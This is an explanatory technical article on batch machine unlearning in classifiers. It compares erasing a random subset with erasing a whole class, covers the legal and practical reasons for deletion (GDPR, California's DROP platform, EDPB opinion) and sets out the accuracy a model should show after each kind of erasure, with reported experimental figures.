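# Batch machine unlearning: erasing a random subset or a whole class from a trained model

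## What is batch unlearning, and what kinds of batch are there?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained machine-learning model so that it behaves as if certain examples had never been in its training data. Batch unlearning does this for many examples at once. The batch may be a random selection from the whole training set or every example of one class, such as all the pictures labelled "shirt" in a collection of clothing photographs. Most of the research concerns classifiers, which assign each input one label from a fixed list. The make-up of the batch matters a great deal for a classifier, because removing a random batch normally leaves examples of every class in the retained data, while removing a class leaves no examples of that class.

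### Why deleting a record leaves its influence behind

An organisation that receives a deletion request can quickly delete the record from its database, but this does not change a model already trained on that record. Training uses examples to set the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its outputs, and deleting the record leaves those parameters as they were. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) note in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* that an adversary who can only send queries to the model can often recover the information.

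*Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) describes how this happens in a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs, when each training example switches on a single input. Suppose there are three examples. The first has input (1, 0, 0) and target 1, the second has input (0, 1, 0) and target 2, and the third has input (0, 0, 1) and target 3. Training starts with all three weights at zero and ends with them near 1, 2 and 3. Deleting the third example from the file leaves the third weight near 3, a value it could only have reached because that example was in the training data. Retraining from zero on the first two examples would leave that weight at exactly zero.

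Here one could set the weight to zero by hand. That wouldn't work for a neural network, because each training step starts from weights that all the earlier examples helped to shape. *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2023) adds that deep networks memorise particular examples, and that the irregular shape of their training objective makes it hard to trace each example's effect on the weights.

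The standard method is to retrain from scratch on the remaining data, so that the new model is never trained on the deleted examples. But retraining takes time and money, and an operator who retrains after every deletion request has to spend both again each time. In *How to Cure Newton for Unlearning Neural Networks?* (Bui, Lu and colleagues, 2026), retraining a network of some 20,000 parameters on clothing images took about a minute. Repeating the fine-tuning of Llama 2, a language model with nearly seven billion parameters, on a set of news items took about 80 minutes. The paper also cites a reported cost of over $100 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4.

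### Exact and approximate unlearning

Let D be the training set, a list of examples (x, y), each with an input x and its label y. The forget set D_f is the part of D whose influence should disappear, and the retain set D_r = D \ D_f is the rest. A learning algorithm A turns a dataset into a model, so A(D) is the original model and A(D_r) is the retrained model. An unlearning algorithm U takes the original model, the training set and the forget set, and produces an unlearned model, U(A(D), D, D_f). Notation varies between papers. Bui and colleagues, for example, write D_e, for "erased set", instead of D_f.

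The starting weights and the order of the examples are usually random, so running A twice on the same data gives two different models. A(D_r) and U(A(D), D, D_f) are therefore probability distributions over models, and unlearning is exact when the two distributions are identical. Retraining is trivially exact, and *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) calls it naive unlearning. Exact methods that need less computation exist for special cases. For least-squares regression, Guo and colleagues show that a single correction step gives exactly the weights that retraining would. Another method splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each part, and later retrains only the models whose parts held deleted examples. Sarmasarkar and colleagues nevertheless consider exact unlearning largely impractical at scale, because the known schemes either suit only simple models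 or sacrifice accuracy to reduce the computation needed for deletion.

Approximate unlearning accepts a small departure from the retrained distribution. The usual way to state how small uses two numbers, ε and δ. For every set S of possible models, both of these inequalities must hold:

Pr[U(A(D), D, D_f) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D_r) ∈ S] + δ

Pr[A(D_r) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), D, D_f) ∈ S] + δ

Let S be the set of models that have any given property. The probability that the unlearned model has the property may be at most e^ε times the probability that the retrained model has it, plus δ, and the same holds with the two models exchanged. With ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.11, so an observer learns almost nothing. With ε = 5 it is about 148, which rules out very little. Guo and colleagues describe δ as an upper bound on the probability that the guarantee with e^ε alone fails. *The Unseen Threat*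 (2026) points out that the definition reduces to exact unlearning when ε and δ are both zero.

The original definition in Guo and colleagues covers the removal of one example. The version that Sarmasarkar and colleagues use also covers batches, because it must hold for every possible forget set, whatever its size. They compare this to the difference between protecting one example and protecting a group in differential privacy, the theory from which the definition comes. Differential privacy guarantees that training would produce nearly the same distribution of models with or without any one example. For a group of k examples, the ε of the guarantee grows to kε, so a guarantee that is strong for single examples can be close to worthless for a large batch. An ε of 0.1 for one example becomes 10 for a hundred, which allows the probability of a given outcome to change by a factor of up to e^10,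 or about 22,000.

Requiring only that the unlearned weights lie near the retrained ones is too weak, as the model with three weights shows. Suppose an unlearning method shrinks the third weight from 3 to 0.01. The correct value is zero, so even this small remainder reveals that the third example was in the training data. Certified methods, meaning those with a proven ε and δ, hide such remainders with random noise. Shang, Zou and colleagues (2026) show in *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* that if the unlearned weights lie within a distance τ of the retrained ones, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation proportional to τ√log(1/δ)/ε is enough for a single release (for ε up to 1). They observe that sufficiently large noise would certify essentially any method, but would make the model less useful.

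Most certified methods also require a convex training objective, roughly one with a single valley, which deep networks lack. Much of the work on deep networks relies on heuristic methods with no proven ε, and researchers judge these by comparing the unlearned model with the retrained model on a few measurements. Forget accuracy is the share of forget-set examples that the model labels correctly. Retain accuracy and test accuracy are the same measure for the retain set and for held-out examples not used in training. A membership inference attack uses a model's outputs to guess whether an example was in its training data. In the basic version that Kurmanji and colleagues use, a 50% success rate means the attacker cannot distinguish forgotten examples from unseen ones.

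Kurmanji and colleagues do not accept the retrained model as the standard for forgetting. They cite a theoretical result that training on two datasets with no example in common can produce arbitrarily similar weights, so matching a retrained model's weights does not prove that the forget set had no influence. They prefer to define forgetting by the purpose of the removal, but they still report a retrained model as the reference in their own experiments, as most of the field does.

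### One batch, a stream of requests, and mini-batches

*On Newton's Method to Unlearn Neural Networks* (Bui, Lu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the 2026 paper, uses "batch unlearning" to mean removing multiple examples simultaneously, whether they form a random subset or an entire class. Guo and colleagues had earlier described "batch removal" for cases in which deletion can wait a little. Their method adds up the gradients of all the unwanted examples (the pull each example exerts on the weights) and makes one correction step for the sum.

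Batch unlearning deletes a single batch with one update, starting from the original model. In sequential unlearning, requests arrive over time and the operator handles them in turn. If the first request covers a group of records G_1 and the second covers G_2, the training set shrinks from D to D \ G_1, then to D \ (G_1 ∪ G_2), and so on with each request. Each update starts from the model that the previous one produced, so an approximation error in one round can carry over into the next. Shang and colleagues study this problem.

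Batch and sequential unlearning differ in the number of updates, and a sequence can consist of batches. In *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* (2026), each group in the stream may be one record, all of a user's records, or all of an organisation's records. Bui and colleagues ran a sequence of batches on CIFAR-10, a dataset with 50,000 training images in ten equal classes. They deleted one class in five rounds of 1,000 images each. After the fourth round, the retain set still held 1,000 images of the class, so the class erasure was complete only after the fifth.

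The word "batch" has an unrelated meaning in ordinary training, where a mini-batch is a small group of examples that the algorithm processes before it adjusts the weights. *Certified Machine Unlearning via Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Chien, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the word in both senses. Its algorithm splits n training examples into n/b mini-batches of size b and adjusts the weights once for each. To unlearn, it runs the same procedure for more passes over the updated dataset. It uses mini-batches even when the request covers a single example, but only a request that covers several at once is batch unlearning. "Full-batch" is also a training term, and describes a method that processes the entire dataset before every adjustment.

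### What a batch can contain

In random-subset erasure, the forget set D_f is a uniform random sample, without replacement, from the training set D. *Towards Natural Machine Unlearning* (He, Li and colleagues, 2024) sets its size with a forgetting ratio, |D_f| / |D|. In class erasure, D_f = {(x, y) ∈ D : y = k}, which is every training example with label k. An operator can also erase several classes together, which *Erase at the Core* (2026) treats as a large-scale form of class erasure.

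FashionMNIST, a standard dataset of clothing images, has 60,000 training images in ten classes of 6,000. A random tenth of the data and one whole class therefore each contain 6,000 images. Erasing the random tenth removes roughly 600 images from each class and leaves about 5,400, while erasing a class removes all 6,000 of its images and leaves the other nine classes intact.

We can describe any batch by the share of each class it contains. If D_f is the batch and D_c is the set of training examples of class c, that share is f_c = |D_f ∩ D_c| / |D_c|. For a random subset, f_c is about equal to the forgetting ratio for every class. For class erasure, it is 1 for the erased class and 0 for the rest. Many realistic batches fit neither pattern.

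The simplest of these is part of one class, where f_c is between 0 and 1 for a single class and 0 for the others. The rest of the class stays in the retain set, so the model still learns what the class looks like. Kurmanji and colleagues reason that the smaller the deleted portion, the better the model should do on unseen examples of that class, which affects how many errors to expect on the forget set.

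A sub-class is a group of related examples within one class. He and colleagues give the example of sharks within the class "fish", in a version of the CIFAR images with twenty broad labels. *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening* (2023) defines sub-class forgetting more loosely, as removing a subset of the examples with a given label, so a few unrelated fish images would also count.

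One user's records may form a whole class or be spread across several, depending on the dataset. In a face-recognition dataset where every label is a person, all the photographs of one person make up a class, so honouring that person's request means erasing a class. In a clothing dataset, one user's photographs may carry many labels. Erasing them would remove a small share of several classes, but they would hardly be a random sample, since they were taken with the same camera and reflect the same taste in clothes.

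Even recent formal definitions of random-subset forgetting can be confusing. *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the removal of an arbitrary subset, much smaller than the training set, whose examples may come from multiple classes. Taken literally, this includes a subset hand-picked from one class but excludes a random subset that covers most of the data. Both kinds of batch appear in the literature under the same name.

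### The shifting meaning of "selective"

The word "selective" has different meanings in different papers on unlearning. Kurmanji and colleagues use "selective unlearning" for removing 100 examples of class 5 from CIFAR-10 or from Lacuna-10, a dataset of faces. They also have a small-scale setting with five classes of 100 training examples each, from which they remove 25 examples of class 0. Bui and colleagues say they follow this work, but they use "selective unlearning" for removing a random 80% of all the training data in FashionMNIST. They chose such a large subset so that they would see a clear change in the model. The 2026 version of their paper keeps the 80% subset and still cites Kurmanji and colleagues as the precedent, but calls the task "sample-level unlearning". In selective synaptic dampening, "selective" describes the method, which weakens selected parameters of the network and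 is applied to whole classes, sub-classes and random subsets.

The table compares these batches with two that are called random subsets. The class shares are calculated from the reported figures, assuming the classes are equal in size.

| Experiment | Name in the paper | Forget set | Share of training data | Share of the classes affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurmanji and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | selective | 100 examples of class 5 | 0.25% | 2.5% of one class |
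| Kurmanji and colleagues, Lacuna-10 | selective | 100 examples of class 5 | 2% | 20% of one class |
| Kurmanji and colleagues, five-class CIFAR | selective | 25 examples of class 0 | 5% | 25% of one class |
| Bui and colleagues, FashionMNIST | selective | 48,000 random examples | 80% | about 80% of every class |
| Li and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | random-subset | 5,000 random examples | 10% | about 10% of every class |
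| He and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | random-subset | a random hundredth | 1% | about 1% of every class |

Averaging the four "selective" results or ranking methods across them would be a mistake, because the retrained models used as the standard of comparison differ. In the CIFAR-10 experiment of Kurmanji and colleagues, the retrained model is trained without one image in 400, so even a method that changed nothing would probably come close to it on retain and test accuracy. In the FashionMNIST experiment, the retrained model is trained on 12,000 images instead of 60,000, which lowers its accuracy. A fair comparison also requires different unseen examples, from class 5 alone when the forgotten set is 100 images of class 5, and from all ten classes when it is a random subset.

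The papers also compare "selective" with class erasure, but they don't separate the effect of batch size from that of composition. Kurmanji and colleagues found selective unlearning harder than class unlearning for all the methods they compared, but their class batch on CIFAR-10 was forty times as large as their selective batch, and both came from the same class. Bui and colleagues used a random subset eight times as large as the class. Neither comparison shows what happens when the number of deleted examples stays fixed and only their spread over the classes changes.

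## Why would anyone need to remove many points at once?

In the 2024 version of their paper, Bui and colleagues argue that batch unlearning is a practical setting for three reasons. A data owner may ask an operator to remove several records together, a class may stop being relevant, or a model owner may prefer to unlearn periodically to save computation. They give no real examples. Such cases exist, but few require removing a random subset or a whole class, and in some the operator could manage without unlearning.

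### Data owners who withdraw many records

Participants in UK Biobank, a British health study of about half a million people, can withdraw at any time, and the study tells researchers whose data they must stop using. Researchers who have trained a model on the data learn of withdrawals in batches, although each participant decided individually.

A company may have to remove the data of a whole group of users, as Everalbum did. Its photo app had kept the pictures of users who had deactivated their accounts. Under a 2021 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission, the company had to delete those pictures and the face-recognition models it had developed with its users' photos. Deleting a model removes the influence of the withdrawn pictures, but also everything else the model learned. Unlearning would be useful in such a case if it satisfied the regulator and left the company with a working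 model.

The largest documented stream of withdrawals comes from California, where the state privacy agency, CalPrivacy, runs the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP). A single request there reaches more than 600 data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, according to CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026). Brokers had to start processing the requests on August 1, 2026. DROP had received over 345,000 requests by mid-July, according to CalPrivacy board slides (2026), so brokers had a large batch to process from the first day.

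In *What the Count Counts*, Tobin (2026) examines an agency release reporting that by late November more than 600,000 Californians were using the platform, with an average of over 200 deletions each. That is about 120 million deletions, or some 200,000 per broker if spread evenly. Tobin points out that the agency doesn't explain in the release how it counts a deletion, and that in an earlier release it referred to profiles "reported deleted" by the brokers. The figures also concern databases, so they don't show how many brokers had trained models on the deleted records or whether any broker changed a model afterwards.

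Rights holders have a similar interest in withdrawing whole catalogues. *Can AI Unlearn Music?* (Houghton, 2026) describes developers who assure musicians that they can withdraw their works later. In the article, Chris Castle of the site MusicTechPolicy warns that a contractual promise to leave works out of future training does not prove that their influence has been removed from an existing model. Castle campaigns for musicians, and the article's claim that unlearning is practically a fiction is too sweeping for small classifiers, which take little compute to retrain. But Castle is right to distinguish future training from an existing model.

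In all these cases the owner determines what is in the batch. Suppose a broker has a model that predicts which households will soon move. The Californians who used DROP include both households that moved and households that stayed, so deleting their data removes some examples from each class, as deleting a random subset would. But they all live in one state and cared enough about privacy to file a request, so the remaining examples may represent similar people poorly.

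### A class that nobody wants any more

Bui and colleagues say a class can lose its relevance through, for example, domain shift, which is a change in the inputs a model receives after training, such as a shop's new range of products. Their class-erasure experiment removes class 0 of a clothing dataset, although nothing about that class had changed.

ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, is a real example of a dataset that retired classes. In 2019 its maintainers announced that they would remove 1,593 of its 2,832 categories of people, with about 600,000 images, because they judged the labels offensive or sensitive. The removal was relevant to models trained on the full collection, but had little bearing on the many classifiers trained on the popular 1,000-class version, which has only three categories of people. The classes were retired because the maintainers reassessed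 the labels, not because what the photographs showed had changed in the world.

An operator who wants a model to stop outputting a label can often just hide it. A classifier computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest one. If a photograph scores 0.5 for "shirt", 0.3 for "coat" and 0.2 for "dress", and the operator excludes "shirt", the model outputs "coat". This takes almost no computation and leaves the weights unchanged. It is enough when the operator keeps the weights private and only cares about the outputs. Kurmanji and colleagues similarly note that when removing outdated data, maintaining accuracy may be the main concern, and a guarantee that no trace remains may be irrelevant.

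Hiding a class's label is not enough when its examples are sensitive. If each class in a face-recognition model is a person, hiding someone's name from the output leaves information about their face in the weights, and anyone who obtains the weights can restore that person's score.

The other alternative is ordinary retraining, which a real domain shift usually requires anyway. A shop that stops selling ties will probably also have new products for its model to recognise, and it can leave out the ties when it retrains the model on those products. Unlearning then helps only until the retraining. Removing a class also doesn't necessarily improve the rest of the model much. When Bui and colleagues retrained their network without class 0, accuracy on the other nine classes' training images rose from 89.9% to 91.2%, a difference about as large as the variation between runs.

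Domain shift is therefore a weak reason to erase a class. A better reason is that the class coincides with something that must be removed, such as one person's face or a category that should never have existed.

### Periodic clean-ups and legal deadlines

The law limits how long a model owner can save up erasure requests to process as a batch. In the European Union, Article 12(3) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives an organisation one month from receiving a request to tell the person what action it has taken. The organisation may extend this by two months where the complexity and number of the requests make that necessary, provided it explains the delay to the person within the first month. It must also respond without undue delay, so deliberately waiting four weeks is not automatically lawful.

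The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025, but these periods still applied in late 2026. The Council of the EU announced the member states' negotiating position on October 21 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations between the institutions could not start until the European Parliament settled its own position.

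California's Consumer Privacy Act gives businesses 45 days to answer a deletion request, with one extension of another 45 days where reasonably necessary. For data brokers the state goes further and prescribes the batches. CalPrivacy's *Processing DROP requests* sets out the cycle:

1. The broker downloads one or more lists of identifiers, such as email addresses or phone numbers. CalPrivacy has hashed them, which means it has turned each into a scrambled code.
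2. The broker puts its own records into the same format and hashes them too, so that equal identifiers give equal codes.
3. Where a code matches exactly one consumer, the broker deletes that person's non-exempt information and directs its contractors to do the same. Where a code matches several people, it stops selling or sharing their data.
4. The broker reports a status for every request and downloads the next list, which contains only new or amended requests, no later than day 45.

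A broker that misses the deadline may be fined $200 per consumer per day, or $2 million a day for 10,000 people. A request filed just after a broker downloads the list can wait 45 days for the next download and another 45 for processing, which fits the warning in CalPrivacy's *Check DROP status* that updates can take up to 90 days to appear. The platform went from about 345,000 requests in mid-July to about 600,000 users in late November, which suggests that a typical list after the first held about 87,000 new requests.

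These limits allow companies to batch requests but not to hold them indefinitely. Suppose a European company runs its unlearning on the first of every month and the job takes three days. The company would miss the one-month limit for a request that arrived on the second, unless it could justify an extension. If it ran the job every three weeks instead, it would have about a week for the computation and its checks. The amount of computation it saves by waiting depends on the unlearning method and the number of requests.

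Of the reasons for removing many points, a periodic clean-up comes closest to producing a random subset, because the requests come from people who mostly don't know each other. But a single event can fill a batch with similar people. If a newspaper reports that a hospital sold its scans, for example, most of the next month's requests may come from that hospital's patients.

### Does the right to erasure reach a model's weights?

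These deadlines apply to personal data, and regulators have disagreed about whether a model's weights contain any. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued that large language models store no personal data, so erasure requests could not be aimed at the model itself. The Irish authority referred the question to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, and noted that those regulators had no common position.

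The board answered in December 2024. In the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), it rejects the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. An anonymous model has to meet two conditions, taking into account all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use:

- The likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training set directly from the model is insignificant.
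- The likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not, is also insignificant.

A model that readily gives a patient's diagnosis when prompted with the patient's name would fail the second condition. If a model meets both conditions, and running it involves no personal data, the GDPR doesn't apply to its operation. National authorities decide case by case whether a model meets them, and the board sets no numerical threshold for "insignificant".

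The French regulator CNIL says in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) that people can exercise their rights, including erasure, over the training data and any model that isn't anonymous. In its view, this generally includes large language models trained on public sources. But CNIL doesn't require retraining after every request. It weighs the sensitivity of the data and the harm that disclosure could do against the cost and feasibility of a remedy. It names two remedies, retraining, which it considers expensive and delicate, and filters that block certain outputs, which it considers imperfect. Like the hidden label described above, a filter leaves the weights unchanged.

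Two other CNIL positions directly affect batch unlearning. CNIL accepts that operators generally cannot yet identify everything a model has memorised about a given person. It also holds that an organisation that cannot identify the people in its training data does not have to keep that data just to answer later requests, even for possible retraining. Many unlearning methods need both the forget set and the retain set. An operator who has lawfully discarded the training data has neither and would need a method that works without them.

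It is settled in the EU that the right to erasure covers training records and that a trained model is not exempt simply because it consists of numbers. There is still dispute about what the operator must do about the weights, including when retraining is proportionate and whether approximate unlearning would satisfy a regulator. Grouping requests may affect whether retraining is proportionate, because one run that serves a thousand requests is harder to dismiss as disproportionate than a run for one.

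Regulators have stronger powers when the training itself broke the law. According to the law firm CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*, the measures the opinion allows include orders to erase part or all of a dataset or to retrain the model. Such an order could cover all the data from one unlawful source, even if no individual had asked for its removal.

Under a 2024 amendment to California's Consumer Privacy Act, the formats in which personal information can exist include AI systems that can output it. For DROP, however, CalPrivacy tells brokers to delete personal information "including inferences" and gives no directions about models trained on it, so a broker could follow all four steps above without changing its models.

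### Faulty data, and what counts as success

Many batches are removed for reasons unrelated to anyone's rights. Kurmanji and colleagues list outdated examples, outliers, mislabelled examples, data that carries harmful biases, and poisoned examples, which an attacker plants in the training set to make the model misbehave. They study three purposes of removal, which require different results.

An operator removing biases from a model wants the highest possible error on the forget set, because its labels reflect behaviour the model should never show. If a hiring classifier learned from prejudiced rejections of applicants, the operator wants it to stop reproducing those decisions altogether.

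In the application called resolving confusion, the forget set contains mislabelled examples that have led the model to mix up classes. Suppose some photographs of cats carry the label "dog". After a successful removal, the model should recognise the cats in those photographs and stop confusing other cats with dogs. High error against the label "dog" is only part of the goal, since a model that classified all those photographs as lorries would also achieve it.

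For user privacy, an unlearned model's error on the forget set should match that of a model retrained without it. If a retrained model would correctly label 85 of 100 withdrawn photographs, because they resemble photographs that stayed in the training set, then an unlearned model that gets all 100 wrong has forgotten too much. An attacker who sees it fail on easy pictures can infer that they were once in the training set and that someone had them removed.

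The same unlearned model can therefore succeed at one purpose and fail at another. Kurmanji and colleagues' method, SCRUB, pushes the model away from its old outputs on the forget set while keeping it near them on the retain set. This can produce a very high error on the forget set, which suits bias removal. For privacy, they add a step that returns to an earlier state of the model, whose forget-set error is closer to the error expected on unseen examples of the same kind.

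Faulty data also produces batches whose makeup depends on the fault. Labelling mistakes between cats and dogs affect only those two classes. Poisoned examples may all carry the one label that the attacker wants the model to output, so removing them takes out part of a single class. A labeller who was careless with everything would spoil a little of each class. Only this last batch would look much like a random subset, so experiments with random subsets provide little evidence about removing the other two.

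### Who asks for deletion, and why it matters

Most evaluations of unlearning use uniformly random forget sets, but Cianfarani and Cohen (2026), in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, argue that real requests will depend on people's wishes, their social circles and the data itself.

Requesters are *adaptive* if their later requests can respond to earlier changes in the model, and *collective* if they can use knowledge of the whole training set. For example, participants in a medical study who don't know each other would act individually, while a guild of romance authors that voted to withdraw all its members' novels would act collectively.

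A third hypothetical example shows a drawback of batching. A company lets people query a model before it publishes the weights, collects deletion requests for a while, and then removes all the requested data in one batch. Bob checks the model, finds that it doesn't reveal his personal information, and makes no request. After the batch removal, the company publishes the model, which now reveals his information. If the company had updated the model after each request, Bob could have noticed the change and asked for deletion before publication.

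To measure how much these properties can matter, Cianfarani and Cohen assume the worst case, in which a requester chooses k deletions to reduce the model's accuracy as much as possible. Their theoretical model divides the population into groups whose members all share one label. The best learning algorithm stores the label of every group it has seen and guesses between two labels for the others. Deleting a group's examples therefore has no effect until the last one is gone, after which the model has to guess for the whole group.

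If a population consists of two equal groups, a training set averaging N examples contains about N/2 from each, with some random variation. The requester may delete up to k = N/2 examples, so for large N, each group has a one-in-two chance of being small enough to delete completely. If the requester deletes one group, the model guesses on that half of the population and gets half of those guesses wrong, so its error rises by 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

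A collective requester knows both sizes and picks the smaller group. This fails only if both groups are too large, which has probability 1/4, so the expected increase in error is 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/16. An individual requester picks without knowing the sizes and succeeds half the time, so the expected increase is 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8. Knowing the training set therefore makes the requester one and a half times as damaging. In another example, with three groups, being able to adapt made an individual requester only about 6% more damaging.

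The experiments used 25,000 images from CIFAR-10 and removed 9,000 of them, 36% of the training data, in rounds of 1,000. One requester chose at random. Another ranked the images by an approximate Shapley value, a measure of how much an example adds to test accuracy, averaged over many possible subsets of the other examples. An adaptive version recalculated the ranking as the deletions went on. With retraining as the unlearning method, the average test accuracies at the end were:

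| Requester | Test accuracy after 9,000 deletions |
|---|---|
| Random | 83.2% |
| Shapley ranking, fixed at the start | 81.6% |
| Shapley ranking, recalculated | 62.7% |

Both requesters deleted the same number of images, so the gap of more than 20 points between the first and last rows comes from the choice of images alone. The order of the deletions doesn't matter, because retraining depends only on which examples remain. Removing the same 9,000 images in a single batch would give the same result. Cianfarani and Cohen prove more generally that when the operator retrains, the best possible collective requester gains nothing from being adaptive. Recalculating helped in the experiment because the fixed ranking was a poor approximation of the most damaging set.

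SCRUB's accuracy, by contrast, rose after the first round and then fell little or not at all, even with the requesters that hurt retraining. Cianfarani and Cohen suggest that some approximate methods may resist adaptive requests better than others. A less favourable explanation is that SCRUB left some useful influence of the deleted images in place. A model trained without those images does much worse, so a model from which their influence has been removed should probably do worse too.

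The study covers one network design and one dataset, and it leaves out countermeasures such as collecting new data to replace what was lost. Few real people would choose their requests to do the most damage. The 62.7% is best read as a warning that tests on random subsets can miss most of the accuracy loss that a determined group could cause with the same number of requests.

### Removing one client's data

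A more ordinary non-random batch contains everything from one contributor. In *Subset-wise Sequential Machine Unlearning*, Bilgiç and Popescu call such a contributor a client, which may be an individual user or a website whose content was in the training data. They consider a client harder to remove than a class. Removing a class mainly affects the boundary between that class and the others, but a client's examples fall into many classes, so the method has to undo their effect on many boundaries while preserving what the other clients contributed to each.

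Standard image datasets don't record who supplied each picture, so Bilgiç and Popescu created ten artificial clients. They divided the images of each class in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 among the clients in random, deliberately uneven proportions. In CIFAR-10, the smallest client received 2,359 images and the largest 7,847, and each had its own mixture of classes. When the researchers plotted the images using features from CLIP, a separate vision model, the classes formed clearer clusters than the clients did.

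The method prepares for removal during the original training. The network learns to identify the client as well as the class. An extra term in the training objective draws the internal representations of one client's images together and pushes those of different clients apart. To remove a client, the operator applies selective synaptic dampening to the parameters that matter far more to that client's images than to the training data as a whole. The operator can then briefly train the network further on the retained data.

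In one test, the network still identified 27% of the removed client's images as that client's after dampening, and a single pass of the further training raised this to 42%. Bilgiç and Popescu therefore also delete the output that stands for the removed client. This prevents the network from naming the client, but hiding a label doesn't show that the information has left the shared layers.

The artificial clients also limit what the comparison with class erasure can establish. Within each class, images were assigned to clients regardless of content, so one client's aeroplanes look like any other's. That alone would make the clients overlap in the CLIP plot. During training the network still learned to identify clients with about 99% accuracy. Since a client's mixture of classes gives only a rough clue, the network must have largely memorised which image belonged to which client. Images from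 a real contributor share more distinguishing features. One hospital's scans come from the same machine, for example, which could make that client easier to isolate than an artificial one, or could make its influence on the model larger and harder to remove.

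## What should the model do after each kind of erasure?

After either kind of erasure, the unlearned model should perform on the forgotten examples as the retrained model does. It should still get most of them right if they were a random subset, but all of them wrong if they were a whole class.

### Deriving the two targets

The retrained model A(D_r) trained on neither the forget set nor the test set. If the forget set is a random sample, and the test examples come from the same source as the training data, the two sets differ only by chance. The retrained model should therefore be about equally accurate on both:

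expected accuracy of A(D_r) on D_f = expected accuracy of A(D_r) on the test set

This accuracy is usually far above zero, because the retain set still contains similar examples. A network trained on thousands of other boots can recognise a boot it was never trained on. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) stress in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* that such correct answers are not a sign of failure. Unlearning in this sense should remove only the additional knowledge the model gained by training on the forget set.

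Class erasure removes every example that could train the model to output the label. A classifier normally converts its scores into probabilities that add up to one. If p_k is the probability it gives to label k, the derivative of the usual training loss with respect to the score for k is p_k − 1 on an example of class k and p_k on any other example. Training moves the score against the derivative, so examples of class k raise it and all others lower it. Retraining without class k leaves only examples that lower the score, so the model stops outputting the label and its accuracy on the forgotten class is zero.

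Both targets follow from the rule that forget accuracy should equal the retrained model's accuracy on unseen examples of the same kind. For a random subset, these are test examples from all classes. If the erased class is T-shirts, they are unseen T-shirts, which the retrained model also misclassifies.

A target of zero does not specify which labels the model should give instead. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) takes the original model's outputs, removes the erased class, and divides its probability among the other classes in proportion to their original probabilities.

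If "T-shirt" were the erased class, an output of 0.80 for "T-shirt", 0.15 for "shirt" and 0.05 for "dress" would become 0.75 for "shirt" and 0.25 for "dress". The paper makes this adjustment for an erased class of frogs and compares the results with a retrained model's outputs.

### The FashionMNIST experiment

The 2024 experiment by Bui and colleagues illustrates both targets. They trained a small image classifier on all 60,000 FashionMNIST training images, then erased either a random 48,000 of them or the 6,000 images of class 0 (T-shirts and tops). The test set has 10,000 images, 1,000 from each class. The main text describes a network with two convolutional layers, which detect local patterns, and two fully connected layers, but an appendix describes a smaller network with one of each, so the design is uncertain. Bui and colleagues kept the network small because some of the methods they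 compared need the full matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which is too large to compute for a big network.

The table gives their results, averaged over three runs, for the original model before any unlearning and for the retrained model. The last column is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between each model's predictions on the forget set and those of the retrained model. It is zero when two models give identical probabilities.

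| Erased batch | Model | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | Test accuracy | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 80% | Original | 88.85% | 88.89% | 87.84% | 0.001 |
| Random 80% | Retrained | 85.43% | 87.40% | 84.88% | 0 |
| Class 0 | Original | 85.95% | 89.85% | 88.38% | 0.021 |
| Class 0 | Retrained | 0% | 91.20% | 81.29% | 0 |

After the random erasure, the retrained model's forget accuracy is within 0.55 points of its test accuracy. The standard deviations between runs are 0.39 and 0.54 points, so the two accuracies agree about as closely as one could expect. After the class erasure, forget accuracy is exactly zero.

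After class erasure, the retrained model's test accuracy is 81.29%, about seven points below the original's, because it can no longer correctly label T-shirts and tops, which make up a tenth of the test images. Its 8,129 correct answers all come from the other 9,000 images, so its accuracy on the nine remaining classes is about 90.3%. The original model probably does slightly worse on those classes. If it recognises unseen T-shirts about as often as the ones it trained on, it gets roughly 7,980 of the 9,000 images right, or 88.7%. Accuracy on the remaining classes would then be between one and two points higher after retraining, perhaps because the retrained model no longer mistakes shirts for T-shirts.

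Test accuracy fell from 87.84% to 84.88% after the random erasure, which is a real loss because all ten classes are still in use.

The divergence column shows that there was little to unlearn in the random subset. Before any unlearning, the original model's divergence from the retrained model is 0.021 for the class but only 0.001 for the random subset. An unlearning method that left the model unchanged would score almost perfectly on this measure.

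### Why the original model is already so close

The explanation lies in how much the model memorised. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined a memorisation score for a single training example i, with input x_i and label y_i:

mem(A, D, i) = Pr[f(x_i) = y_i when f is drawn from A(D)] − Pr[f(x_i) = y_i when f is drawn from A(D \ {i})]

The first probability is the chance that a model trained on all the data gives the example its label, and the second is the same chance for a model trained without that example. Suppose a photograph of a cat is labelled "chair". A model trained on it may answer "chair" 95% of the time, while a model trained without it would almost never do so, giving a score near 0.95. For an ordinary cat labelled "cat", both probabilities may be 0.98, giving a score of zero.

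Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024) argue in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* that unlearning an example is trivial or unnecessary if the model hasn't really memorised it. The model's predictions on that example barely depend on having trained on it, so the original model already resembles one retrained without it.

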